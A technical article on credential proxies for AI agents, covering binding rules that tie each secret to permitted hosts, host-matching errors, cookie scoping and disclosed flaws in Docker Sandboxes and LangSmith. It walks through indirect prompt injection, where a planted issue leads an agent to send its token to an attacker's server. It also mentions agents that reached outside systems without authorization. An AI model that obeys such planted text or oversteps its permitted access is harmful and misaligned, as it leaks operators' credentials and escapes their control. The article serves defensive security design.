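# Binding injected secrets to permitted destinations and removing them from responses

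## What a credential proxy does and how an agent could misdirect it

A credential proxy is a program that adds real API keys or access tokens to the requests an AI agent sends, so that the agent can use a service without holding the secret. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, read files and call web services on someone's behalf. Most of those services require a bearer credential, a string that works for whoever presents it, and operators have mostly left these strings where the agent can read them. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports an audit of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell start-up file held twelve API keys, including a GitHub token. Another agent kept all its credentials in a file that any process on the machine could read.

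Jin, Guo and Cheung point out in *CapSeal* (2026) that an agent that can use a credential in this arrangement can also reveal it. A credential proxy ("the proxy") lets the agent use the credential without holding it. The agent instead holds a placeholder, a worthless string that stands in for the secret. The proxy runs outside the agent's control and replaces the placeholder with the real secret as the request goes out, which is called substitution. Some proxies instead use overwriting, which sets the authentication header to the real secret regardless of what the agent put there. The service that receives the request is called the upstream.

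### One request, step by step

Suppose an operator has a GitHub token and wants an agent to use it at api.github.com and nowhere else. The agent's environment contains a variable, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, whose value is a placeholder. (Varlock's *Credential proxy*, the manual for one such product, advises giving the placeholder the shape of a real key where client libraries check the format before sending anything.) The agent wants to know which account it is working under, so it prepares this request:

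```
GET /user HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer PLACEHOLDER
```

The first line gives the method (`GET`) and the path (`/user`), and the lines below it are headers. The Host header names the site the request is for; the newer HTTP/2 protocol puts this in a field called `:authority`. A request that creates or changes something usually has a body after the headers.

None of this crosses the network unencrypted, because the request travels over HTTPS, which is HTTP inside an encrypted TLS connection. The documentation of mitmproxy, a general-purpose intercepting proxy, describes the steps for intercepting such a connection, and a credential proxy adds one more.

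1. The agent's HTTP client connects to the proxy and sends `CONNECT api.github.com:443`. CONNECT is the HTTP method that requests a tunnel, and its target, as MDN's *CONNECT request method* explains, consists of a host and a port and nothing more. An ordinary proxy would now open a connection to that host and copy bytes blindly in both directions.
2. The proxy replies that the tunnel is ready, and the client begins the TLS handshake, in which the two ends agree on keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. The client's opening message includes the host name it wants, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). Servers need this because many sites with different certificates can share one IP address.
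3. The proxy opens a TLS connection of its own to GitHub, using that name, and checks GitHub's certificate. It then generates a certificate for api.github.com, signs it with its own certificate authority, and completes the client's handshake. The client accepts the certificate because the operator installed that authority in the agent's environment beforehand.
4. The client sends the request above. The proxy decrypts it, substitutes the real token for the placeholder, and sends the result to GitHub over the second connection.
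5. GitHub responds, and the proxy passes the response back to the agent, preferably after looking for the token in it, since some services echo what they receive.

The placeholder is inside the encrypted request, so a proxy that only copies bytes cannot find or replace it. The proxy therefore has to terminate the agent's TLS connection and open a second one to the upstream server, with the decrypted request readable in the proxy's memory between the two.

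Two details of the sequence matter for security. First, the client writes the destination's name in three places (the CONNECT line, the SNI and the Host header), and the protocols don't require them to match. SNI normally travels unencrypted, so equipment that cannot read the request can still read the name, although *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues) specifies an extension that hides it. Second, a proxy that rejects a CONNECT over HTTP/1.1 must close the connection, a rule that *Security Considerations for Optimistic Protocol Transitions in HTTP/1.1* (Schwartz, 2026) added to the standard. If the connection stays open, the proxy can mistake bytes that an untrusted program meant for the tunnel for a new request from the trusted client that forwarded them.

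Some credential proxies don't use CONNECT. In the deployment that Maiti describes, the agent sends an unauthenticated request to a local address, and a companion container adds the key and forwards the request to api.anthropic.com. The agent in that example never states the final host, so it cannot lie about it. However, someone has to set up a route for each service, whereas a CONNECT proxy works with most existing software unchanged.

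### How the token reaches the wrong server

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will retrieve, such as a web page or a document, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) attributes this attack to an external adversary, who cannot talk to the agent directly, and describes this threat model as the most constrained of those it covers, yet highly realistic. For coding agents, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists pull requests, git histories, project instruction files and tool responses among the places these instructions can appear. A manipulated agent is one whose requests an attacker influences, by this route or another.

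Suppose the GitHub agent is reading through the open issues of a public repository, and one issue tells it to confirm that its token works by sending the usual Authorization header to attacker.example. If the agent complies, its client sends a CONNECT for attacker.example, completes a handshake, and transmits a request with the same placeholder in the same header. A proxy that replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in outgoing requests will send the real GitHub token to the attacker's server, even though the agent never saw the token.

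TLS does not prevent this, because the certificate check establishes only that the proxy has reached the server it named, not that the server should receive the secret. The owner of attacker.example can obtain a valid certificate for that domain and pass the check.

An allowlist, the list of hosts an agent may contact, doesn't prevent every misdirected secret either. Maiti's research agents may contact api.anthropic.com, api.github.com and api.linear.app. Such a list would stop the request to attacker.example, but a proxy with no further check could still send the GitHub token to Linear. To prevent this, the proxy needs to check each secret separately. Before replacing a placeholder with the secret, it compares the actual upstream with a binding rule, the operator's statement of where that secret may go. If they differ, the proxy refuses the request or forwards it with the placeholder unchanged.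 Varlock forwards it by default, so hosts without a rule remain reachable but receive only the worthless placeholder.

### The confused deputy

The fault is older than AI agents. Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), from an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it sufficient, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

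Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. He rejected the obvious fixes. Checking for the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files in the directory unprotected, including any added later. Blocking all writes to the directory would stop some people who had a legitimate reason to write there. His solution was a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it.

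The proxy corresponds to Hardy's compiler, the token to the compiler's licence, and the URL to the file name. The operator supplies the token and the agent supplies the URL, so a proxy that doesn't check the destination will send the token wherever the agent directs it. Putting attacker.example on a blocklist would repeat the first of the patches Hardy rejected. A binding rule is closer to his remedy because it attaches the permitted destination to the secret. It still falls short of a true capability, which would involve no names, because the proxy has to compare names that the agent wrote.

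The agent itself is a second deputy that can be confused. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices, a message in the inbox requests a payment, and a finance sub-agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service authenticates the caller correctly but cannot detect that a stranger's text prompted the call. A proxy can avoid being confused itself, because comparing a destination with a rule is a deterministic operation, but it cannot stop such text from misdirecting the agent.

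### What the attacker controls

A proxy designed for well-behaved requests will fail, so the threat model should assume that the attacker chooses every byte of the request, including all three statements of the host name, as well as the timing, number and order of requests. It should also assume that the attacker can run code in the sandbox, the restricted environment where the agent works. Coding agents execute arbitrary code by design, and NVIDIA notes that controls inside the agent application can't monitor what happens once a subprocess takes over. The attacker also controls attacker.example, including its certificate, DNS records and responses. In 2026 AI laboratories disclosed that their own agents had reached outside systems without authorization, so the adversary may be the agent itself, even when no outsider is feeding it text.

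To defend against these attacks, the operator has to protect three things: the proxy's memory, which holds the real secrets; the rules, because an agent that can edit them can permit attacker.example; and the network path between the proxy and the upstream, where nobody may read or redirect the traffic. A route around the proxy is less serious, at least for the secret, because a program that takes it has only the placeholder to send.

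These are assumptions, and a default installation may not meet them. According to Varlock's manual, the Varlock proxy runs on the same machine and under the same user account as the agent, so a determined agent can start a process that the proxy doesn't monitor and fetch the secrets from the same source the proxy uses. The proxy refuses the agent's requests to reload its rules, but it recognizes the agent by markers that the agent can remove. For both problems, the manual recommends adding a sandbox, container or virtual machine, without which even a careful binding rule gives very little protection.

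### Using a secret without reading it

If those assumptions hold, binding can prevent the agent from reading the secret while still letting the agent use it. Binding defends against the first of two threats that *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists separately. The first is token theft, in which an attacker extracts a credential and replays it from somewhere else. The second is the confused-deputy case, in which an authorized agent uses the credential in a way nobody intended.

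Binding a credential to permitted destinations is useful because a stolen token works from any machine, outside the operator's logs and limits, until someone revokes it. A manipulated agent behind a proxy has to send each request through the proxy, where the operator can record it, slow it down or block it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) calls the credentials agents hold today "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". Binding stops them from being exportable but doesn't narrow their scope. If the GitHub token can delete repositories, a manipulated agent can still delete them through api.github.com, because the proxy's host check allows requests to that address. Narrower permissions at GitHub, or a human who approves deletions, would address that.

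Varlock guarantees that a secret is sent only to permitted hosts, with the explicit caveat that a permitted host may still return the secret in its response.

### A test of vault-mediated execution

There is little published evidence on whether such proxies work. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work at Corvic AI and tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault. In this product, the agent's code receives a list of connector identifiers. Each connector is a record that ties a secret to one configured origin (a scheme, host and port) and to the header that should carry it. A trusted component outside the sandbox adds that header to requests for that origin. Because the identifier stands for both the secret and its destination, it is closer to Hardy's capability than a placeholder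 that isn't tied to a destination.

On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran two scripted experiments inside the product's Python sandbox, one with a connector for GitHub and the other with a connector for FRED, an economic data service. They recorded the expected outcome of every probe beforehand, and all 16 security probes matched. A request to GitHub's `/user` endpoint succeeded although the calling code supplied no credential. Searches of the environment variables and twelve common credential locations found nothing. Public echo services, which return whatever request they receive, showed no Authorization header. OpenAI's API, called while the GitHub connector was attached, returned a missing-authentication error. Requests to two cloud metadata addresses, where a machine can often get its own credentials, timed out.

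The FRED connector failed because its configuration put the key in an Authorization header, and FRED, which expects it in the query string, rejected the call. Kenney and colleagues fairly count this as a functional failure with a secure outcome, but it weakens the rest of that experiment. They argue that a key's absence at an echo service means little unless an authenticated call to the proper host also succeeds, and no such call to FRED did. The evidence for origin binding therefore comes mainly from the GitHub run, which sent requests to two echo services and one unrelated API.

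Their wider assessment scores eight threats before and after the vault is added, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from one to five. The score for stealing a credential by sending it to another origin falls from 20 to 4. Indirect prompt injection falls from 25 to 12, and a connector with excessive permissions falls only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the pattern fits the distinction between reading a credential and using it. The researchers say the most valuable next experiment would be to run an injection benchmark against a deployment of this kind.

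The 16 probes also did not include a chain of redirects, a host name whose address changes between the check and the connection, or a permitted destination under an attacker's control. A proxy could pass all 16 and still leak the token in any of these cases.

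## Writing a rule that says where each secret may go

fnox is a command-line tool that stores secrets and supplies them to programs. It includes a credential proxy, and the manual for that proxy, fnox's *Credential proxy*, gives a complete binding rule for a GitHub token. The rule has five fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `secret` | the token stored as `GITHUB_TOKEN` |
| `domain` | api.github.com |
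| `paths` | `/repos/example/**` |
| `methods` | GET, POST and PATCH |
| `header` | Authorization |

Under this rule the proxy substitutes the token only in GET, POST and PATCH requests to api.github.com whose path starts with `/repos/example/`, and only in the Authorization header. The rule has no lines for the scheme and port because fnox fixes them at HTTPS and 443 for every rule. A `GET /user` request, which looks up the account behind the token, doesn't get the token because its path falls outside the rule.

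### What each field stops

The `secret` field limits the rule to one credential. Without it, the rule would let any secret the proxy holds go to api.github.com, and an agent could send the operator's Linear key to GitHub by putting that key's placeholder in the header.

The host in the rule determines which server receives the token. If the rule doesn't name a host, the proxy sends the token to any server the agent names, including attacker.example. fnox accepts only exact domains here, so the rule above doesn't cover github.com. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines, allows more hosts. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, its built-in GitHub service adds the developer's token to requests for six hosts, including gist.github.com and raw.githubusercontent.com. Each extra host gives a manipulated agent another place to use the token.

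If a rule leaves out the scheme, the agent could request `http://api.github.com`, and the token would cross the network unencrypted. Because plain HTTP has no certificates, anyone able to redirect the traffic could also pose as GitHub and collect the token. A redirect to HTTPS from the real server doesn't help, because the first request has already carried the token. fnox refuses plain HTTP requests to a host that has a rule.

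The port matters most on shared machines, where each port can belong to a different program. Suppose a company runs its issue tracker on port 443 of an internal server and lets developers start test programs on higher ports of the same server. A rule with no port would let the agent send the tracker's key to any of those programs. The certificate check may not catch this, because a certificate names a host, not a port.

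Scheme, host and port determine who receives the token. GitHub receives it whatever the method and path, so those mostly limit what the agent can do with it. fnox's rule leaves out DELETE, so the agent can't send the request that deletes a repository, even if the token would allow it. Without the `paths` line, the agent could use the token on every other repository it can reach, or send a POST to `/gists` and publish a private file there. A path restriction can occasionally protect the secret too, by excluding a path that echoes requests.

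A rule permits every method it lists on every path it lists. If the operator adds `/user` to the list of paths so that the agent can look up its account, the rule also permits `PATCH /user`, which edits the account's profile. The lookup needs a separate rule that allows only GET.

Some products leave most of these fields to the operator's code. In Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), the proxy is a short JavaScript program, and the introductory example attaches a secret to every request for github.com, whatever its method or path. Another example in the post blocks every method except GET. An operator could combine the two examples, but would have to think of doing so.

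### Why an allowlist is not a binding rule

An allowlist names hosts but not secrets. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a sandbox product that configures the two separately. Its `allowedHosts` setting lists the hosts a sandbox can reach, and a handler for each host adds the secret.

Suppose a proxy relies only on the three-host allowlist of Maiti's research agents (Anthropic, GitHub and Linear) and holds one secret for each host. That allows nine pairings of secret and host. The operator wants three of them, and each of the other six gives one company's credential to another company. With n services, n² − n of the n² pairings are wrong, so an agent with ten services can send a secret to the wrong host in 90 ways without leaving its allowlist.

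Allowing hosts that need no secret adds more wrong pairings. Cloudflare's sample allowlist includes npmjs.org, a site for JavaScript packages. Adding it to the three hosts above creates three more wrong pairings and no right ones. Allowlists also tend to grow for reasons unrelated to secrets. Dupuis admits in *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec* (2026) that he has granted his own agents things like a firewall rule "that was quicker to open than to narrow".

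The operator still needs an allowlist, because binding protects only the secret. A manipulated agent with unrestricted network access can still send source code to attacker.example. In fnox's default mode, strict, the binding rules also serve as the allowlist, so the proxy refuses any host without a rule. This is simple and safe, but it also blocks a package registry that needs no secret, unless the operator writes a rule for it.

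### Where method and path stop helping

Restricting methods works only if the service does what the method names. Some web frameworks accept a header such as `X-HTTP-Method-Override`, which dates from when many clients and firewalls passed only GET and POST. If the upstream accepts this header, a POST that carries it with the value DELETE reaches the application as a DELETE, so a rule that permits POST also permits any method the header can name. The proxy should remove override headers from any request that will carry a secret, or refuse the request. Some frameworks read the same instruction from a form field or the query string, and for those the operator has to find out what the upstream accepts.

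Even when nobody overrides it, a request's HTTP method is only a rough guide to the harm the request can do. fnox's sample rule leaves out PUT, which GitHub's REST API uses to merge a pull request. But the API also has a POST endpoint that merges one branch into another, and a PATCH to a repository's own path can make a private repository public. The pattern `/repos/example/**` covers both paths. An operator who wants an agent to open issues and comment on them should list the paths for issues and comments, not everything under the account name.

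Method and path reveal almost nothing about what a GraphQL request does. The client describes the data or change it wants in a query language and sends that text in the request body, usually as a POST to a single path, which at GitHub is `/graphql`. A request that lists issues therefore has the same host, method and path as one that deletes a branch. fnox's sample rule excludes `/graphql`, which is safe but breaks some commands in GitHub's own command-line client. If the operator adds the path, the agent can do whatever GraphQL and the token's permissions allow, in any repository the token can reach.

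To do better, the proxy has to parse the body. It could then refuse mutations, GraphQL's term for operations that change data. It would have to examine the whole document, since one document can contain several operations and a separate field selects the one to run. Some servers also accept a hash in place of a stored query, so the proxy has no query to parse. A stricter proxy would accept only query texts on an approved list, but it would still have to check the variables, which often hold the repository's name. For most operators, a second token for `/graphql` is probably less work, and GitHub can limit a token to selected repositories.

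### When a request doesn't match

If a proxy finds no matching rule, it can forward the request with the placeholder unchanged, refuse the request, or stop the sandbox. All three keep the secret from the wrong server, so the choice depends on the other risks.

Forwarding suits an agent that has to read widely on the web, where nobody can list the hosts in advance. It is Varlock's default for hosts without a rule, and fnox offers something similar in its permissive mode. If the request goes to an attacker, they get a worthless placeholder, but also everything else in the request, including any private file the agent put in the body. In permissive mode, fnox also tunnels traffic for unmatched hosts without decrypting it, so the proxy can't detect a placeholder inside, and the operator loses one of the better signs that someone has manipulated the agent.

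Refusal is the better default for a coding agent that uses a known set of services, and also when the host is right but the method or path is wrong. If the proxy forwarded a forbidden DELETE with the placeholder still in it, GitHub would reject the credential, and whoever read the error would probably conclude that the token had expired. If the proxy refuses the request itself, it can give the real reason. Cloudflare's examples return status 403 for a host outside the list and 405 for a forbidden method. According to fnox's manual, the token stays out of such a request, but the manual doesn't specify whether the proxy then forwards or refuses it. An operator can find out by sending one.

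Stopping the sandbox makes sense when an innocent explanation is unlikely and the next request could do damage. A GitHub placeholder in a request to a host that no rule mentions is a reasonable candidate, but a misconfigured client library can cause the same mismatch. An automatic stop also lets anyone who can plant text in a public issue halt the agent at will. It seems best to reserve stopping for repeated mismatches in one session and for secrets whose misuse would do serious damage, such as a key that deploys to production. Pausing the sandbox is better than deleting it, because someone will want to find the text that prompted the request.

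Operators face the same choice when enforcement fails. GitLab says in its guide to the Duo Agent Platform sandbox that if a job can't create the sandbox, the agent runs anyway without the network rules, and the job log shows a warning. Since version 19.6, a group's owners can make the job fail instead. A credential proxy must take the stricter option and add no secrets if it can't load its rules.

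### Who may change a rule

The rules have to be out of the agent's reach, but a default installation of fnox, like Varlock's, doesn't ensure this. fnox keeps its rules in a configuration file on the developer's machine, and its manual warns that a process running as the same user can bypass the proxy or request the secret from fnox directly.

GitLab's way of managing network rules would also suit binding rules. Group owners set a baseline of permitted domains, and each project can extend it through a configuration file. GitLab reads that file only from the project's default branch, so an agent's edit on a working branch has no effect until someone merges it. This works as long as the agent's own token can't merge into the default branch.

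Rules can also change by design during a session. Cloudflare lets the operator's code, running outside the sandbox, open the network for a package installation and close it afterwards. Docker has separate installation and running phases, and its proxy stops adding credentials to requests for installation-only domains before the agent starts. A token for a private package registry can therefore be out of use by the time the agent reads its first web page. According to Docker's manual, however, a domain stays open for injection if any credential for the running phase targets it, even one for a different service.

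The problem is harder when a third party writes the rule. Docker distributes agent configurations as kits, which Dupuis describes as container images that specify which agent runs, which tools it gets and what it may touch. A kit also specifies the domain where the proxy should add a secret, the header that should carry it and the hosts that the sandbox may contact. The kit's author therefore drafts the binding rule. The developer supplies the secret and approves its use, and that approval is the main check on the rule.

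### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

On 30 November 2026, Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, disclosed a flaw in that approval. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, after a developer approved a harmless kit, a later update to the kit could make Docker's proxy send the developer's real key to an attacker. The approval step was a fairly recent safeguard. Docker introduced it in version 0.43.0, the first affected version, according to Faisal (2026) in *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*.

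Docker keeps approvals in a file on the developer's machine. Each entry lists a service, such as `github`, the mechanism (a stored API key or an OAuth sign-in), and the domains the developer approved. IT之家's Chinese-language news report *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* says that on later runs the software checked only whether the developer had approved the service, and did not compare the kit's current destination with the recorded domains. Faisal adds that the approval wasn't tied to a particular kit or version either.

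Suppose a kit requests permission to use the GitHub token at api.github.com, and the developer approves. The kit's author then publishes an update that changes the destination to attacker.example. On the next run, the software finds an approval for `github`, takes the destination from the updated kit, and adds the real token to requests for attacker.example without prompting the developer. The attack doesn't require escaping the virtual machine or tricking the language model. An allowlist offers little protection here, because the same update can request network access to the new host.

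The log recorded the connection to the attacker's server as allowed but didn't record that the proxy had added a key, so an administrator would have seen an ordinary permitted connection. fnox logs the method, domain and path of each request, along with the name of the injected secret but never its value. Such a log would have shown `GITHUB_TOKEN` next to attacker.example.

The flaw affected every version from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0, and all thirteen built-in services that shared the faulty code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Endor Labs rated its severity at 8.2 out of 10. Docker stores these secrets globally by default, so a stolen key would usually be the one that every sandbox on the machine used. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* notes that the demonstration used a test Anthropic credential and that the disclosed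 findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. The logs omitted the injections, so the lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody exploited the flaw.

Docker released the fix, version 0.55.0, on the day of the disclosure. It restricts credential injection to destinations the developer approved, with separate lists for API keys and OAuth. It also treats a binding with no approved destination as missing. This avoids a common ambiguity, because a program can interpret an empty list as allowing either no destinations or all of them.

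Upgrading does not secure a key that has already leaked. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to review their earlier approvals and to replace keys if they find suspicious activity. The old logs can help because they show the connections, and an unfamiliar host among them is a reason to replace the key. Endor Labs also recommends a review whenever someone repeatedly runs a kit from a reference whose contents can change, such as a tag or a branch. Because the current kit format is an ordinary container image, an operator can instead pin a kit to a hash of its contents so that it can't change unnoticed.

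### Approving a pair

LangSmith, a platform for monitoring AI applications, had a related flaw with no approval step. The Hacker News reports that Miggo Security found the flaw, CVE-2026-25750, in both the cloud and self-hosted editions. The `baseUrl` parameter in the page's URL set which server received the signed-in user's bearer token, and LangSmith didn't validate that parameter. Anyone who got a user to follow a link naming their own server could therefore receive the token, along with the user's ID and workspace ID. The flaw had a severity score of 8.5, and LangSmith fixed it in version 0.12.71, released in December 2025.

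One condition would have stopped both flaws, and it also rules out the six wrong pairings that an allowlist permits. Let A be the set of approved pairs (s, d), where s is a secret and d is a destination. The proxy may send s to d only if

(s, d) ∈ A.

An allowlist tests only whether d appears in some pair in A. The affected versions of Docker Sandboxes tested only whether s appears in some pair, and LangSmith tested neither. Suppose A pairs the GitHub token with api.github.com and the Linear key with api.linear.app. The allowlist test lets the GitHub token go to Linear, and Docker's old test lets it go to attacker.example. Running both tests would block attacker.example but still let the GitHub token go to Linear, because the token and the host each appear in A, but not in the same pair.

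The destination in this condition consists of the scheme, host and port, plus the method, path and header if the rule restricts them. The proxy should take these values from the request it is about to send and look up A in a place that neither the agent nor the kit's author can write to.

An approval then lapses when the destination changes, because the new pair isn't in A. A kit needs new approval if it adds a domain, a method or a wider path, but not if it only drops a domain. The prompt should show what has changed, because a developer who sees the same question about GitHub twice, with no sign that the host is different, will probably agree again.

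What counts as a change of secret is less obvious. Docker can fetch a token by running a command on the developer's machine, and by default it fetches a fresh copy after 55 minutes. If an approval depended on the token's exact characters, it could lapse every hour, and the developer would learn to approve the prompts without reading them. If it depended only on the secret's name, it would still apply after someone replaced a read-only token with one that can delete repositories. The developer is really approving the use of an account with certain permissions. A proxy usually can't work out those permissions from the token, so the operator should store a more powerful token under a new name, which no existing approval covers.

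The bindings file that Docker documents has no field for the kit's identity, so a developer's approval of one kit appears to cover any other kit that requests the same service at the same domains. The token still goes only to GitHub, but a kit the developer never considered could use it. Recording the kit and its version in the approval would prevent that, but the developer would then see a prompt for every update.

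In an automated build, nobody can answer a prompt. If no binding exists, Docker's software starts the sandbox without the credential, and prints a warning if the kit declared the credential as required. A lapsed approval should be handled the same way, even though the agent may then fail at its task.

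## Choosing between exact hosts and wildcards: lessons from cookies and OAuth

The proxy can check the condition (s, d) ∈ A only if it can tell whether the host in a request matches the host in the rule. For a single host, it compares two strings. Operators often want one rule to cover many hosts, because a service may spread its API over several host names or create a new one for each region or customer. A rule for `*.example.com`, where the asterisk is a wildcard that stands for any name in that position, covers them all. It also covers names that don't exist yet, so the operator has to know who could create them.

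Domain names form a hierarchy that runs from right to left. In api.github.com, `com` is the top-level domain, `github` is the name that GitHub registered beneath it, and `api` is a name that GitHub added itself. Each part separated by dots is called a label. GitHub decides which names exist under github.com, but anyone can register notgithub.com. Most matching errors come from code that compares characters instead of whole labels.

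### Matching errors

Each check in this table is meant to recognize GitHub's hosts, and each accepts a host that an attacker could own.

| Faulty check | A host it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|
| the host ends with `github.com` | notgithub.com |
| the host starts with `api.github.com` | api.github.com.attacker.example |
| the pattern `api\.github\.com` occurs somewhere in the host | www.api.github.com.attacker.example |
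| the whole host matches the pattern `api.github.com` | apixgithub.com |

The suffix check fails because it has no dot in front of `github`. Ory's *v26.3.2*, the release notes for a family of login and access-control programs, describes this error, in which the pattern `https://*foo.com` matched `https://evilfoo.com`. The prefix check fails because the right-hand end of a name determines its owner, and whoever owns `attacker.example` can put any labels in front of it. Programmers often make this mistake by checking that a URL begins with `https://api.github.com`, without a slash after the host.

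The last two checks use regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Many matching functions accept a pattern anywhere in the host unless it is anchored with `^` for the start of the text and `$` for the end. An unescaped dot stands for any character, so it also matches the `x` in apixgithub.com. The documentation of httpjail, a tool that restricts a program's network requests, shows both a correct pattern, `/^api\.example\.com$/`, and a simpler test, `r.host === 'github.com'`. The second is better for a single host because it has no anchors or backslashes to forget.

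Correct patterns can also break when someone edits them. Lunar.dev's *http proxy route configuration* lists allowed domains as `"^api\\.example\\.com$"`, with two backslashes because the quoted string uses one up. In a JavaScript string, a single backslash before a dot disappears without warning, and the pattern then accepts any character in that position. Adding a second host requires parentheses around the alternatives. Without them, as in `^api\.github\.com|api\.linear\.app$`, the `^` applies only to the GitHub host and the `$` only to the Linear host, so the pattern accepts api.github.com.attacker.example.

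Comparing whole labels avoids all of these errors. If the host has labels h₁.h₂…hₙ and the rule has labels p₁.p₂…pₘ, an exact rule matches when n = m and hᵢ = pᵢ for every i. A rule that starts with a one-label wildcard matches when n = m and hᵢ = pᵢ for every i ≥ 2. Domain names are case-insensitive, so the proxy should convert the host and the rule to lower case before comparing them. It also has to extract the host from the URL correctly, which is a separate problem.

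A matcher needs tests with hosts that nearly match. Protegrity's *Domain Matching Rules* lists several that its software rejects, including notexample.com and example.com.evil.com. When a rule names hr.example.com, the software also rejects the parent domain, a sibling and a name one level further down. But it treats www.hr.example.com as the same host, because it strips a leading `www.` from both names before comparing them. A credential proxy shouldn't do this even if it may be convenient for web pages, because DNS doesn't guarantee that the two names lead to the same server.

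### What the asterisk covers

The meaning of `*.example.com` varies between products. In Infisical, a secrets manager with its own agent proxy, the asterisk matches exactly one label, so `*.github.com` covers api.github.com but not a.b.github.com or github.com. According to *Domain Rules*, the manual for the network tool Surge, the asterisk can match across dots, so `*.example.com` also covers a.b.example.com. Palo Alto Networks' *DNS Proxy Rule and FQDN Matching* describes a firewall that compares whole labels but lets an asterisk stand for one or more of them. If an operator copies a pattern from that firewall into a one-label proxy, some requests will fail. Copying in the other direction is more dangerous, because the rule silently covers more hosts than before.

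fnox changed its behaviour recently. As late as 21 October 2026, its manual ruled out wildcards altogether, but a week later the manual allowed one at the front of a domain. The asterisk matches one label, so `*.s3.example.com` covers bucket.s3.example.com but not s3.example.com or a.b.s3.example.com. Releasebot's *fnox Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the announcements for each version, mentions no such change up to version 1.42.0 of 20 October. An installed copy may therefore be older than the feature. Before relying on a wildcard, an operator should send requests from the installed version to one host that should match and one that shouldn't.

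fnox also accepts these patterns in `allow_domains`, a list of hosts the agent may contact without credentials. The manual's example includes `*.githubusercontent.com`. A wide pattern does less harm there than in a binding rule, because those hosts never receive the token.

Wildcards are even riskier in a proxy that uses overwriting, because the agent doesn't have to include a placeholder. If one of Infisical's header rewrites covers `*.example.com`, the proxy will attach the API key when an agent fetches a picture from a public page on blog.example.com, even if nobody has manipulated the agent.

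Overlapping patterns also make it harder to see which secret a request will carry. Infisical prefers an exact host to a wildcard, then a pattern with a specific port, then the longest matching path. If two services still tie, it uses the one whose name comes first in the alphabet, so renaming a service can change the secret that reaches a host. A proxy could refuse to load two rules that tie in this way, which would turn an accident of naming into an error message. (Infisical has deprecated this proxy in favour of a product called Agent Vault, although existing services still work.)

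### How browsers decide where a cookie may go

Browsers have had the same problem since the 1990s. A cookie is a short string that a website gives to a browser, which returns it with later requests. Many sites use cookies to remember that a user has signed in, which makes those cookies bearer credentials. The browser attaches cookies automatically, even when a different site caused the request, so it needs a rule about which hosts may receive them.

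The website sets that rule when it creates the cookie. Suppose accounts.example.com sends this header:

```
Set-Cookie: session=SECRET; Domain=example.com
```

If a cookie's Domain attribute is example.com, the browser sends the cookie to example.com and any subdomain the user visits, at any depth. For an attribute value D, a host h matches if h = D or if h ends with a dot followed by D. The dot excludes notexample.com, but blog.example.com still matches. If an outside agency runs the blog, its server receives a credential that can open the user's account when the user visits.

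If a site leaves out the Domain attribute, the browser returns the cookie only to the host that set it. Some developers expect the opposite, that naming a domain will narrow the cookie's reach. Browsers later added a way for sites to require a host-only cookie. If a cookie's name starts with `__Host-`, the browser accepts it only if it has no Domain attribute, is marked for HTTPS, and covers every path.

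Cookie scoping has no port field. A browser returns a cookie set on port 443 to a program on port 8443 of the same host, so cookies have the shared-machine problem that a fixed port prevents. An Infisical pattern without a port can have the same problem because it matches any port.

### The Public Suffix List

The Domain attribute needs a limit on how broad a domain it can name. If `attacker.com` could set a cookie for `com`, every site under that suffix would receive it. An early Netscape specification tried to prevent this by counting dots. It required two dots in a domain under `com` and a few similar suffixes, and three elsewhere, which allowed `.example.com` and blocked `.co.uk`. It also blocked domains such as `.example.de`, which have only two dots but are legitimate because Germany registers names directly under `de`. No count can work everywhere, since each registry decides the level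 at which it sells names.

Browsers now use the Public Suffix List, which volunteers started at Mozilla and still maintain. A public suffix is a name under which unrelated people can create names. Adding one label in front of it gives a registrable domain, which normally has a single owner. For example, `co.uk` is a public suffix and `example.co.uk` is a registrable domain. A browser therefore lets `shop.example.co.uk` set a cookie for `example.co.uk` but not for `co.uk`. Some entries contain wildcards or exceptions to handle registries that sell names at different levels.

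The list has two sections. The ICANN section, named after the body that coordinates top-level domains, covers suffixes such as `com` and `co.uk`. The private section covers domains whose owners let customers create names beneath them. GitHub, for example, hosts websites under `github.io`, so `alice.github.io` and `mallory.github.io` can belong to unrelated people. If `github.io` weren't on the list, Mallory's site could set cookies that Alice's site would receive, and a cookie that Alice's site carelessly set for all of `github.io` could reach Mallory's.

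A missing entry causes no visible error. The owner of a hosting domain has to request a private entry and may never do so. Programs also often carry their own copy of the list, which goes out of date as new suffixes appear. In both cases, the program treats the domain as the property of one owner and lets secrets pass between unrelated sites under it. Some libraries also ignore the private section unless the programmer asks for it, which has the same effect as deleting every hosting provider from the list.

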